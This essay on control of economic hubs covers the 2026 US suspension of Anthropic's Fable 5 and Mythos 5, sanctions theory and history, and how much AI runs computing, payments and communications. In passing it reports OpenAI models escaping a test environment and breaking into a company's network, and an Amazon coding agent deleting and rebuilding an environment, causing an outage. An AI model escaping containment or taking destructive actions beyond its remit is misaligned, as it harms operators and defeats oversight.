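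The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have copies, a government can't recall them by giving the developer an order. Running a copy still requires hardware. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have just enough memory to hold this model and run it. A government can restrict the sale of such chips, and the developer can keep its next model private, so a downloaded model will gradually fall behind even though it keeps working.

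This also limits how much a suspension can improve safety. Kimi is one of the Chinese open-weight model families. If Anthropic's tests were right, people outside American control already had a model that could do what had alarmed officials.

### What users could switch to

Most users lost Fable 5 after having it for three days. They could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which also answers the requests that Fable 5's filters block. Few businesses can have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in that time, so a suspension after a year of use would have done far more damage.

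Users of Mythos 5 lost more, because the model was, in Anthropic's view, better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. The loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But the order did not cover Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had been giving to partners since April, so those who had it could presumably keep using it.

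Other American companies offered the easiest replacement. GPT-5.5 was still available, and the EU had secured access to a cybersecurity version of it in May, as DigitalToday reported. But on 26 June OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. A second American supplier is good protection against problems at the first, but an order from Washington could affect both.

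Chinese open-weight models are outside American jurisdiction. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers them comparable to American models and much cheaper to run, though other estimates put them several months behind. Five members of the US Senate (2026) warned in August that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, which reflects investors' hopes more than customers' decisions. They also cited a company that used a Chinese model to investigate after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into its network. The company did so because overcautious safeguards on American models got in the way, not because it feared a cutoff. Anthropic's new filter makes the problem with safeguards slightly worse.

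An organization that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not have to send data to China. The senators still worry about censorship and espionage, and a user can't easily inspect what a model learned in training. Organizations that don't want to depend on either the American or the Chinese government can use models from European developers such as France's Mistral, but these developers are much smaller than the leading American companies.

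### The G7 summit and the Mythos models

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised access to American models with Lutnick, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). The leaders discussed letting "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the models despite the restrictions.

French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment, and he promised more money for French AI, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the G7 summit, also worried about losing access, according to *World leaders want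 American AI*. Indian companies have a lot at stake. Tata Consultancy Services alone plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a need to "build out and diversify", according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026).

These leaders were already worried about dependence. The European Commission had presented a package in early June to strengthen European technology, and Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The suspension strengthened their case for policies they had already chosen.

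Allied access to Mythos remained in dispute after the controls ended. Washington was still deciding which allies could use the model when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 July, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, had been able to evaluate it at first, partly because Anthropic had restricted Mythos to vetted partners long before the government stepped in. An ally therefore needed approval from both Anthropic and Washington.

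The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait for both. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but the European Commission confirmed on 1 July that ENISA still had none, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. Techzine reported that Glasswing had by then grown to about 200 organizations, including NATO. A summary of the press coverage, *Anthropic grants EU cybersecurity agency access to test restricted Mythos 5 model*, adds that neither ENISA nor the British government's AI institute could get the newer Mythos 5.1.

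The EU has some leverage of its own. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a spokesperson said the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers over AI companies began in August. But a regulator's right to examine a model would not let European hospitals or power companies use it to find flaws in their own systems.

### Whether the suspension was coercion

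Coercion requires a demand that the target can meet. The US government made no public demand of foreign users or their governments. A programmer in Toronto or a ministry in Paris could do nothing to get Fable 5 back, whereas ZTE had been able to pay a fine and replace its board. The controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards, as one would expect of a safety measure. Reiners calls the order a knee-jerk response and points out that a government has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than shutting down its most profitable companies.

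The government's treatment of Anthropic looks more like coercion. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. In June the government kept Anthropic's customers from using its newest products until the company made changes and promises. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. But none of the commitments Anthropic published concerned military use, and some continued earlier cooperation. If the order was meant to settle the dispute with the Pentagon, it has not visibly done so.

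The safety explanation only partly accounts for the order's focus on foreigners, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Fear of Chinese or Russian intelligence explains restricting some foreigners, but not Canadians or the company's own foreign employees. When Lutnick relaxed the rule, American organizations regained access first, and allies had to request it.

Washington could now ask for favors without making a threat, as in Hirschman's account, whether or not it had intended this. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, in late June, possibly as one such favor. But France had dropped its objections because of informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls. The EU's negotiator, Roberto Viola, also wanted guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get it, according to Reiners, which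 suggests that Washington was not trading access for membership.

### Guarantees or less dependence

Reiners believes the United States could calm European fears by guaranteeing access. It wants its allies to use American AI rather than Chinese, so a guarantee would serve its own interests. But it would be hard to make a guarantee that allies believe. Lutnick imposed the controls with one letter and removed them with another, and Iran's banks had already learned that one president's promise does little to bind the next. A law would be more reassuring. The five senators want a public framework for such restrictions, and Rasser proposes mutual recognition with allies and a review agency with milder remedies than a shutdown. But even a good law would probably allow exceptions for emergencies, and officials treated the June jailbreak as an emergency.

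Others see dependence itself as the problem. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed that Europe and Canada could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. On this view, Washington's intent matters little, because a mistaken safety order cuts off the same users as a coercive one. The EU and Canada are now looking for alternatives and for ways to bargain together. But a European frontier model would take years and would still need chips designed in America.

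A government can protect itself more cheaply by keeping an open-weight model installed and tested on its own machines. If it lost access to the best American models, it would still have one that was only months behind. That is probably good enough for translation or office software. It is much less useful against an attacker with a better model, so the allies still have reason to want a guarantee from Washington for cyber defense.

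## When control of a hub produces compliance

A target gives in when it expects exclusion from a hub to hurt it more than meeting the demand would. This explains much of the difference between Renault and Maersk, which left Iran in 2018 to keep their American business, and Russia, which continued its war after losing the use of nearly half its reserves. The suspension of Fable 5 changed little about how its foreign users behaved, because Washington had demanded nothing of them.

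### The compliance condition

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) base a theory of economic power on how a target's losses from complying compare with its expected losses from refusing. In a simplified version, the target would lose L if the controller cut it off and D if it met the demand, and p is the chance of a cutoff if it refuses. If complying makes the target safe from a cutoff, it complies when pL is greater than D.

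The French company Total, for example, had reason to leave Iran even if it thought a cutoff was unlikely. It had invested at most €40 million in its Iranian project. Even if it expected to earn ten times that, a 5 percent chance of losing its $10 billion American business would have outweighed the gain. For a company that hides its dealings, p also depends on how likely investigators are to find out. BNP Paribas had a great deal to lose and still moved money for Sudan for years, presumably because it thought nobody would catch it.

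A target that complies may still be cut off. Let p be the chance of exclusion if it refuses, q the chance if it complies, L the loss from exclusion, and D the loss from complying. The target gives in when (p − q)L > D. Suppose L is 100, D is 30 and p is 80 percent. If q is 10 percent, compliance reduces the expected loss from exclusion by 70, so the target gives in. If q is 60 percent, compliance reduces it by only 20, so the target holds out, even though exclusion would hurt just as much. Iran moved toward the second case when the United States restored its sanctions in 2018.

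L is also only an expectation. Veetil (2026) points out in *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* that neither side may know the full effects of a sanction when it begins, and the forecasts for Russia in 2022 were badly wrong.

A controller that cuts off a target loses customers and may provoke retaliation, so its threat is credible only if it can bear these consequences. Clayton and colleagues assume that a dominant country loses nothing by excluding one small firm, because the rest of the network carries on as before. Excluding a large economy can harm the controller, as Britain found in 1914.

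To estimate how unevenly such costs fall, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, model trade among eighty economies and cut each of the 3,160 links between two countries in turn. In the median pair, one country loses 4.4 times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. They also find that in 32 of 36 decisions to start trade sanctions between 1998 and 2022, the side that started them had less to lose.

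Governments seem to start sanctions mostly when they have less to lose than the target. But the United States and China made 17 of the 36 decisions, and they have less to lose than nearly every partner, so their decisions would fit this pattern almost no matter whom they sanctioned. The test also covers only the decision to start sanctions, so it doesn't show which governments give in to them.

### Why the last few points of market share matter

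The size of L depends on what the target can buy elsewhere. Suppose a country buys financial services from several foreign suppliers that are imperfect substitutes for one another. The *elasticity of substitution*, e, measures how readily buyers switch: if one supplier becomes 1 percent more expensive than another, purchases from it fall by about e percent relative to the other's. Economists often assume that e is constant, which gives a simple formula for the *price index* P, the lowest cost of one unit of the combined service:

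P^(1−e) = a₁p₁^(1−e) + a₂p₂^(1−e) + …

Here pᵢ is supplier i's price and aᵢ reflects how useful buyers find its service. Each term's proportion of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. If suppliers with a combined share s withdraw, the sum shrinks to (1 − s) of its former size. When e is above 1, the price index therefore rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(e−1)).

With e = 5, losing suppliers that hold 50 percent of spending raises the index by about 19 percent. Losing 90 percent raises it by 78 percent, and losing 99 percent raises it by 216 percent. The formula depends on how much supply remains, and each halving of the remainder multiplies the index by 1.19. Going from 98 to 99 percent control therefore raises the index by the same proportion as going from 50 to 75 percent, because both halve the remainder.

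A small rival can therefore greatly weaken a hub's threat. If a hub with 90 percent of the market loses 10 percentage points to a newcomer, the price increase it can threaten falls from 78 to 50 percent. The newcomer, with its 10 percent share, can threaten an increase of less than 3 percent, so most of the lost leverage disappears instead of passing to the rival. Clayton and colleagues use this result to dispute a common view in Washington that China's small share of world finance poses little danger to American power. They also conclude that countries could gain a good deal of security by diversifying at a few chokepoints without changing most of their trade.

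For financial services they use a much lower elasticity, 1.78, because good substitutes are hard to find. Losing suppliers with 90 percent of the market then multiplies the price index by about 19, and losing those with 80 percent multiplies it by about 8. The elasticity of any product is also likely to be lower in the first weeks of a cutoff than after a year. If it starts at 1.5, losing suppliers with half the market quadruples the index. Once buyers have adapted and the elasticity has reached 5, the increase is only 19 percent. The low initial elasticity helps explain why China's restrictions on magnets worked so quickly.

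The price index covers only imports of one input. The total loss also depends on how much of the input firms use and whether they can buy it at home. In 2019 the United States supplied, on average, 22 percent of other countries' imported financial services and 9 percent of their other imports. The United States and its allies together supplied 78 percent of the financial services and 54 percent of the other imports. Putting these averages into Clayton and colleagues' full formula gives a loss of about 2.5 percent of firms' profits if the United States acts alone, and about 17 percent if its allies join. Finance makes up 5 percent of spending but about two-fifths of the 17 percent loss. Washington therefore had good reason to want Europe's help against Iran in 2012.

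In the simplest version of the model, profits are a fifth of national income, so a 17 percent loss of profits is about 3.5 percent of income. That would be a serious recession, but governments have accepted worse to keep something they considered vital.

These figures rest on the strong assumptions that the cutoff is complete, with no smuggling, and that the remaining suppliers don't raise their prices, however many customers come to them. They also assume that firms have time to find the best substitutes, but that the country doesn't build a new industry. Finally, they assume that suppliers outside the coalition ignore its threats, which is often untrue. For example, Chinese banks gave Russia less protection than their size suggested when they began refusing Russian payments in 2024.

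Broad categories can also hide a chokepoint. Finance here includes insurance, and a service such as SWIFT is probably far more concentrated than the category as a whole. Clayton and colleagues also looked at whether Russia bought fewer financial services from the American coalition after 2014, but their data sources give different figures for how far the coalition's share fell.

### What the sanctions record shows

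The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Its 1990 edition rated 40 of 115 cases since 1914, about a third, as successes. The three economists scored how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, each from 1 to 4. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession with several causes could qualify.

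In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, or about 4 percent of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force. In most of the rest, the target had never conceded or the dispute was only about trade. Much of the disagreement is about how much sanctions contribute when a government also uses force.

Sanctions may still be a good choice even if they often fail, because the alternatives may do worse. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that full compliance almost never happens, and that sanctions should be compared with what would have happened without them.

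Counting only imposed sanctions also misses the threats that worked. A target that expects sanctions to do more harm than conceding has reason to give in before they start, so the cases in which sanctions begin tend to be the difficult ones. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the TIES dataset, which addresses this by including threats that governments never carried out.

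The TIES dataset has 1,412 cases, 845 with sanctions and 567 with only a threat. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 576 cases succeeded, 262 of them at the threat stage. Looking only at imposed sanctions would therefore miss 45 percent of the successes. Governments got at least a settlement in 46 percent of the cases that ended with a threat and in 37 percent of those that went on to sanctions.

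The overall success rate depends heavily on how outcomes are counted. It is 27 percent if only full or partial concessions count as successes and every unknown outcome counts as a failure. It rises to 56 percent if settlements also count as successes and unknown outcomes are excluded.

*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) uses a model to explain the poor record of imposed sanctions. Some targets are weak and would give in once sanctions began, while others are tough and never would. The government making the threat can't tell which kind it faces, so a weak target may bluff, hoping the government will back down. Suppose 60 of 100 targets are weak, and 40 of these give in to the threat. If the government then sanctions the other 60, it succeeds only against the 20 bluffers, a third of the time, although the policy as a whole has worked on 60 of the 100 targets. In the model itself,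 imposed sanctions work at most half the time.

But Morgan and Kobayashi tested the model's more specific predictions on the TIES data and found no support for them. One was that a threat will work more often when carrying it out would cost the sender little. Threats often work, but perhaps not because two governments are weighing each other's costs. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest studying legal enforcement and how individual firms adjust. That focus fits dollar clearing well, since banks' compliance departments handled much of the enforcement. It also agrees with earlier research by Daniel Drezner, which Gurney and colleagues cite, on how financial sanctions work through banks' risk calculations.

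Very little of this record is about hubs. The sanction types in TIES include embargoes, asset freezes, travel bans and cuts in aid, but not exclusion from a network. Nearly half the cases are purely trade disputes, and the data end in 2005, seven years before SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. So we can't use a success rate of a third, or of a half, to estimate how often control of a hub produces compliance.

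On the strict definition, sanctions by several countries together succeeded in 51 percent of cases, against 31 percent for those by a single country. This has some bearing on coercion through hubs, which often requires allied cooperation too. But governments may also find it easier to cooperate when the demand is modest, so cooperation may not explain the whole difference.

### The seven cases side by side

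Because there are no statistics on hubs, the historical cases are the best evidence available. The table has a separate row for each of Iran's two disconnections, for American controls on chips, and for Chinese controls on rare earths.

| Case | Hub | Controller | Demand | Outside option | Cost to the controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | London's credit, insurance and shipping | Britain | None; the aim was to weaken Germany | Trade through neutral ports | High: lost business and American anger | Britain gave up most of the measures within weeks |
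| Iran, 2012–2015 | SWIFT | EU, under American pressure | Limits on the nuclear program | Poor | Low | Iran accepted limits in return for relief |
| Iran, from 2018 | SWIFT | United States, by threatening SWIFT | Twelve changes, including an end to enrichment | Poor, but some Chinese refineries kept buying oil | Low, apart from a quarrel with Europe | No comparable concession |
| European companies, 2018 | Dollar clearing | United States | Leave Iran | Almost none for international business | Low | Most large companies left |
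| Russia, 2022 | Reserves, mostly at Euroclear | EU and allies | End the war and pay for the damage | Energy sales, gold and yuan | Moderate: legal risk and risk to the euro | No change of policy; a somewhat weaker war effort |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | American online services and payments | United States | Drop the case against Israeli leaders | European email and software | Low at first, but Europe began to look for its own cloud | The arrest warrants stayed in force |
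| China, from 2022 | Advanced AI chips | United States and allies | None; the aim was to slow China's AI | Domestic, smuggled and rented chips | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation | Much less compute, but models only months behind |
| United States, 2025 | Rare earths | China | Withdraw recent tariffs and technology controls | A few weeks' stock and few other refineries | Lost exports and new competitors | American concessions within months |
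| Users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic's servers | United States | None of users; safer models from Anthropic | Older Claude models, GPT-5.5 and open-weight models | Americans lost access too, and allies lost trust | Anthropic changed its safeguards; access returned after 18 days |

Several of these measures could not have produced compliance, because the target had no way to comply. Germany in 1914 and the foreign users of Fable 5 could have done nothing to end their cutoffs. Russia did face a demand, but rebuilding Ukraine would have cost more than the sum Russia would have got back. The clearest comparison is between the Chinese telephone companies ZTE and Huawei, which both depended on American technology. Only ZTE was given terms, and it met them.

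Where the target could comply, what it had to give up mattered at least as much as the harm. Iran's two disconnections suggest this, although Europe's support also changed between them. In another paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that companies make attractive targets because a dominant country can ask them for concessions that hurt them little and benefit it much more. Most European companies lost only a minor market by leaving Iran, but their departure helped American policy a lot. A country that coerces a government loses some of that advantage, although the government may be able to influence firms that the coercing country can't reach.

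China's modest demands in 2025 fit this pattern, but overall trade between the two countries would not have predicted its success. Bhattathiripad and Veetil rate the United States as the stronger side, estimating that a complete break in trade would cost the United States 0.56 percent of its economic activity and China 1.37 percent. The United States still made concessions. Total trade is a poor guide to leverage when one side controls a specific input that the other cannot quickly replace.

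The comparison has two weaknesses. These cases are well known because somebody carried out a threat in public, so the table probably misses quiet threats that worked, just as counts of imposed sanctions do. The compliance condition also can't predict anything if we judge a demand easy to meet just because the target accepted it, since it would then fit any outcome. For companies, accounts and court records give some idea of D without looking at the outcome. Nobody can look up how much Iran's leaders value uranium enrichment, so the condition is much better at predicting the behavior of banks than that of governments.

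### Leverage that governments did not use

Governments often did less harm than they could have. Farrell and Newman argued that the United States did not cut adversaries off from the internet partly because it lacked suitable institutions. But institutions have proved fairly easy to build. Lacking one may delay a government's use of a hub by some years, but is unlikely to prevent it for good. China had no modern licensing system for rare earths in 2010 and used one to great effect in 2025. In June 2026 the United States shut down two AI models with a letter of doubtful legality.

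States' fear of harming themselves has been a more lasting limit. Britain abandoned most of its plan because it was hurting British bankers and Britain's most important neutral partner. In 2022 the EU at first spared the banks that handled its payments for Russian energy. It acted against Sberbank and seaborne crude only after its members had had more time to find other suppliers, which suggests that economic cost, rather than principle, had held it back.

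Restraint is harder to identify, because a government that holds back on principle looks much like one protecting its own interests. The two are hard to tell apart even in theory, since restraint can benefit the dominant country in Clayton and colleagues' basic model. If that country takes everything it can from those who depend on its financial services, other governments foresee this and keep their firms away from those services altogether. If it can commit to taking less, for example through an international organization, other countries keep using the services and both sides are better off. The open internet of the 1990s fits this account, since American restraint helped American companies win users worldwide.

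The model also implies that restraint has to be believable in advance. A president's restraint this year does little to reassure governments that are planning their payment systems for the next twenty years.

### Punishing and governing

A skeptic could accept all of this and still deny that controlling a hub gives anyone power over a society. A government that can freeze Russia's reserves can make Russia poorer, but it can't choose Russia's ministers or run its schools. The ability to cut people off is enough to punish them, but governing requires them to follow a ruler's instructions day after day, including in matters that no threat covered.

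The compliance condition supports the skeptic, because L limits the total cost of the controller's demands. Suppose exclusion is certain and would cost the target 100. The target will meet three demands that cost it 30 each. A fourth would bring the total to 120, and the target would do better to refuse them all and be excluded. A state makes thousands of demands on its citizens. A controller that tried to do the same through a hub would soon reach the limit, and every demand would give the target another reason to look for alternatives, and finding them would lower L.

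Exclusion also works better for forbidding actions than for compelling them. A bank can always comply with a prohibition by doing less business. In 2016, John Kerry encouraged European banks to return to Iran, but the threat that had driven them out was no use in persuading them to take that risk.

In one narrow field, though, American control of dollar clearing does look like government. Written rules apply every day, even to payments that no American official will ever see. Repeated punishment helped make this routine, and it worked because the banks could not do without dollars, the rules were fairly clear, and investigators could read the payment records. Iran's government depended on dollars only in part, and the other two conditions did not hold.

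How far such control spreads may depend on people inside the target country. Gurney and colleagues divide foreign pressure into two phases. At first, companies and citizens pass the pressure on to their own government. Once the government notices the source, it begins to organize resistance. The researchers have tested the idea only in simulations, but they cite political scientist Leonard Schoppa's study of trade disputes, which found that American pressure on Japan worked better when it strengthened Japanese groups that already wanted the change. Britain had relied on similar local groups in nineteenth-century Argentina.

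A government may recognize the pressure and still be unable to stop it. The EU's blocking statute, for example, failed to keep European companies in Iran.

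## What AI systems run in computing, payments and communications today

In all the cases so far, people decided whom to cut off, even where software carried out the order. An AI system may have one of three levels of control over a hub. It may only *carry out tasks* assigned to it, such as writing a program. It may *make routine decisions*, as a fraud filter does when it declines a card without human review. Or it may have *final authority*, the power to change or stop the whole operation. This power belongs to whoever holds the keys and access rights, owns the company or controls the building.

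In late 2026, AI systems carry out many tasks in computing, payments and communications, and make routine decisions in parts of all three. A fraud filter, for example, can decline a million payments a year, but the bank has final authority because it can switch the filter off. Companies, central banks and governments still have final authority over the major hubs.

### Code, cooling and repairs in data centers

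AI does more of the work in programming than in most other jobs. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by early 2026 the share was about half. Google's engineers review the code and decide whether to accept it before it goes into use, but they have less time to check each piece as AI produces more.

AI also helps run data centers. In 2025 Google described how its AI system AlphaEvolve had improved Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's computers. A computer with no free memory can't take another job, so any spare processing power it has goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google preferred this rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read it and predict what it would do.

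Google gives AI more freedom over cooling, which an AI system has directly controlled in some of the company's data centers since 2018. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use and chooses among them. A separate control system checks the choice against safety limits set by the operators, who can take over at any time.

Repairing faults is riskier because an AI agent may need permission to change or delete important systems. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which interrupted a cost-tracking service in part of China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed badly configured access rights, not AI, but both explanations can be true, since the agent chose the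 deletion and the access rights allowed it. A company that gives an agent an engineer's permissions may unintentionally give it final authority over some changes.

### Fraud filters and AI agents that pay

Payment companies have used AI to detect fraud for decades. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, trace neural networks that scored the risk of card payments back to the 1990s. Visa now has a system that scores individual payments between bank accounts in milliseconds and can automatically approve, decline or flag them. However, in a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), only 2 percent of AI uses were fully autonomous, though 55 percent involved some automated decision-making.

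AI agents that buy things are newer. A shopper might ask an agent to find a winter coat for at most $150 by Friday. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the shopper signs a digital *mandate* containing these limits. The agent compares shops and proposes a coat for $130. Ordinary software checks the signature, price and date, and the payment then goes through the usual fraud and sanctions checks. If a dishonest website gets the agent to choose a $170 coat, the software rejects the payment regardless of the agent's reasoning.

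Other companies use similar limits. According to Anchorage Digital's *Who Banks the Agents?*, Visa lets customers set conditions on a digital substitute for their card number, while Mastercard ties each substitute to a particular agent and merchant. Some services also required a final human decision. For example, ChatGPT's Instant Checkout asked users to tap "Buy", according to FXC Intelligence.

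These limits cap what an agent can spend, but it can still spend the money badly, for example by buying a poor coat for $149. Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that many agents might react to the same information in the same way at once, which individual spending limits would not prevent. Liability is uncertain because most payment rules require each payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder, and a mandate may cover purchases that the holder never saw.

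Settlement, the final movement of the money, still follows fixed rules. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post by Davidovic and Tourpe on the Bank of England's staff blog, explains that payment systems are designed so that the same input always produces the same result. Banks rely on this to match their records and to know who legally owns the money. An AI agent may give different answers to the same question, so Davidovic and Tourpe recommend keeping agents out of settlement and using them for the earlier steps. They cite tests by the Bank for International Settlements in which a general-purpose AI model managed a bank's cash sensibly, holding some in reserve and paying urgent bills first. The model decided when to send payments but did not run the system that settled them.

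AI agents handled only an estimated 0.4 percent of the world's online purchases and 0.2 percent of their value, according to research that Mastercard cited in July 2026 (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected the agent business to remain "very small" through 2027.

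Transaction counts can make payments by AI agents look like a larger business than they are. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) mentions a report of more than 150 million transactions through x402, a standard that lets an agent pay for an online service as part of its request for a web page. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites an estimate that agents settled $73 million in 176 million blockchain transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, or about 41 cents each. CHIPS, the private dollar clearing system in New York, moves $73 million in about three seconds.

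### Network traffic, rankings and answers

Routers still choose the paths for most internet traffic by fixed rules. AI mostly adjusts the network around them. Mobile phone operators, for example, use it to predict quiet hours and switch off some transmitters to save power. The TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. China Mobile's goal for 2025 was level 4.

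AI also helps decide which traffic gets through. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a bot, and website owners can block requests with low scores. On 18 November 2025, a file that the model needed doubled in size, and the software that loaded it crashed because it could not handle so many entries. ChatGPT, X and many other sites became unavailable for several hours. They went down because their traffic depended on that software, not because the model had made a bad decision.

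Ranking systems influence much of what people see online. YouTube said in 2018 that its recommendations drove more than 70 percent of viewing time. The system chooses videos for each viewer on its own, because employees couldn't make that many choices, but the company decides what the system should aim for. Governments have acted to limit companies' control over these systems. The United States forced TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of the app's American business, and since January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors has run that business and overseen its recommendation system. The European Union requires the largest platforms to offer a ranking that isn't based on a profile of the user.

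Chatbots are a newer source of information. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute in Oxford, only 7 percent of people said they got news from chatbots each week, though the figure was 15 percent among those under 25. A chatbot usually writes one answer instead of listing several sources as a search engine does, so its users are less likely to notice what is missing. When public broadcasters from 18 countries tested four assistants in 2025, they found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers about news.

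### Three outages

AI did not cause any of the three recent failures below, so they show how much people depend on some of these hubs and on ordinary automation.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update contained 21 input fields, but the software was built for 20. The mismatch made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed the computers, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024). CrowdStrike corrected the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million devices had already received it. Some recovered after a restart. Others crashed before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99 percent were back online ten days later.

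*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals monitored. Of the hospital services whose recovery could be timed, most were back within six hours, but about 8 percent were out for more than two days. At ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, computers crashed 8,647 times and 729 needed repair by hand. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how nurses there used mobile phones to keep giving medication when nearby computers failed. It also helped that the CrowdStrike update arrived shortly after midnight, when few of the servers that delivered patient records were in use.

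The largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost an estimated $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage, according to *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024). Insurance covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of that. Delta Air Lines alone claimed $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what it owed Delta to less than $10 million. In Britain, where cash was one fallback, withdrawals from cash machines rose sharply on the morning of the outage, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*.

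The euro area's payment failure happened on 27 February 2025. The European Central Bank (ECB) and four national central banks run T2, which settles large payments between banks, and T2S, which settles trades in securities. T2S began to fail at 8:07 a.m. and T2 at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025) by ESMA, the EU securities regulator. Both resumed at about 6 p.m. A piece of storage hardware had broken, and so had the mechanism that should have replaced it. Staff first suspected the database and hesitated to switch to the backup site because doing so might have copied the error there.

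The central banks opened an emergency channel, but banks had to enter every payment by hand. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that only a few dozen payments went through that way, well under 0.1 percent of the hundreds of thousands that T2 and T2S normally handle in a day. More than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly and poor, received their welfare payments late. Many workers and pensioners in Austria were also paid late. If the outage had happened a day later, many more salaries and pensions would have been due. Nobody has published a total for the losses.

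The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* puts T2's availability at 99.8 percent, so T2 still met its target of 99.7 percent for the year. T2 is open for about 16 hours each business day, so the target allows roughly 12 hours of failure a year, which could all fall on one payday.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, failed in northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025. Its software maintains a directory that other computers use to find DynamoDB, a database that many Amazon services depend on. One program writes new versions of the directory, and three others apply them independently. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how one of the three fell behind and replaced a recent version with an old one, just as another was deleting old versions. The deletion left the directory with no address for DynamoDB in that region, and the software could not repair it.

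Engineers restored the directory by hand in less than three hours. By then the system that managed Amazon's servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and full recovery took about fourteen and a half hours, longer for a few customers. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But some functions outside Virginia also depended on it, and the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Amazon turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it.

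### Suppliers, substitutes and manual operation

A bank that uses AI may depend on a cloud company and a model developer as well as its own systems. In the 2024 survey of British financial firms, outside suppliers provided about a third of AI uses. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. The top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud suppliers named. Model supply was less concentrated than cloud supply, but only 17 percent of AI uses then relied on the large general-purpose models that a few companies dominate. Model supply has probably become more concentrated as firms have adopted more of these models.

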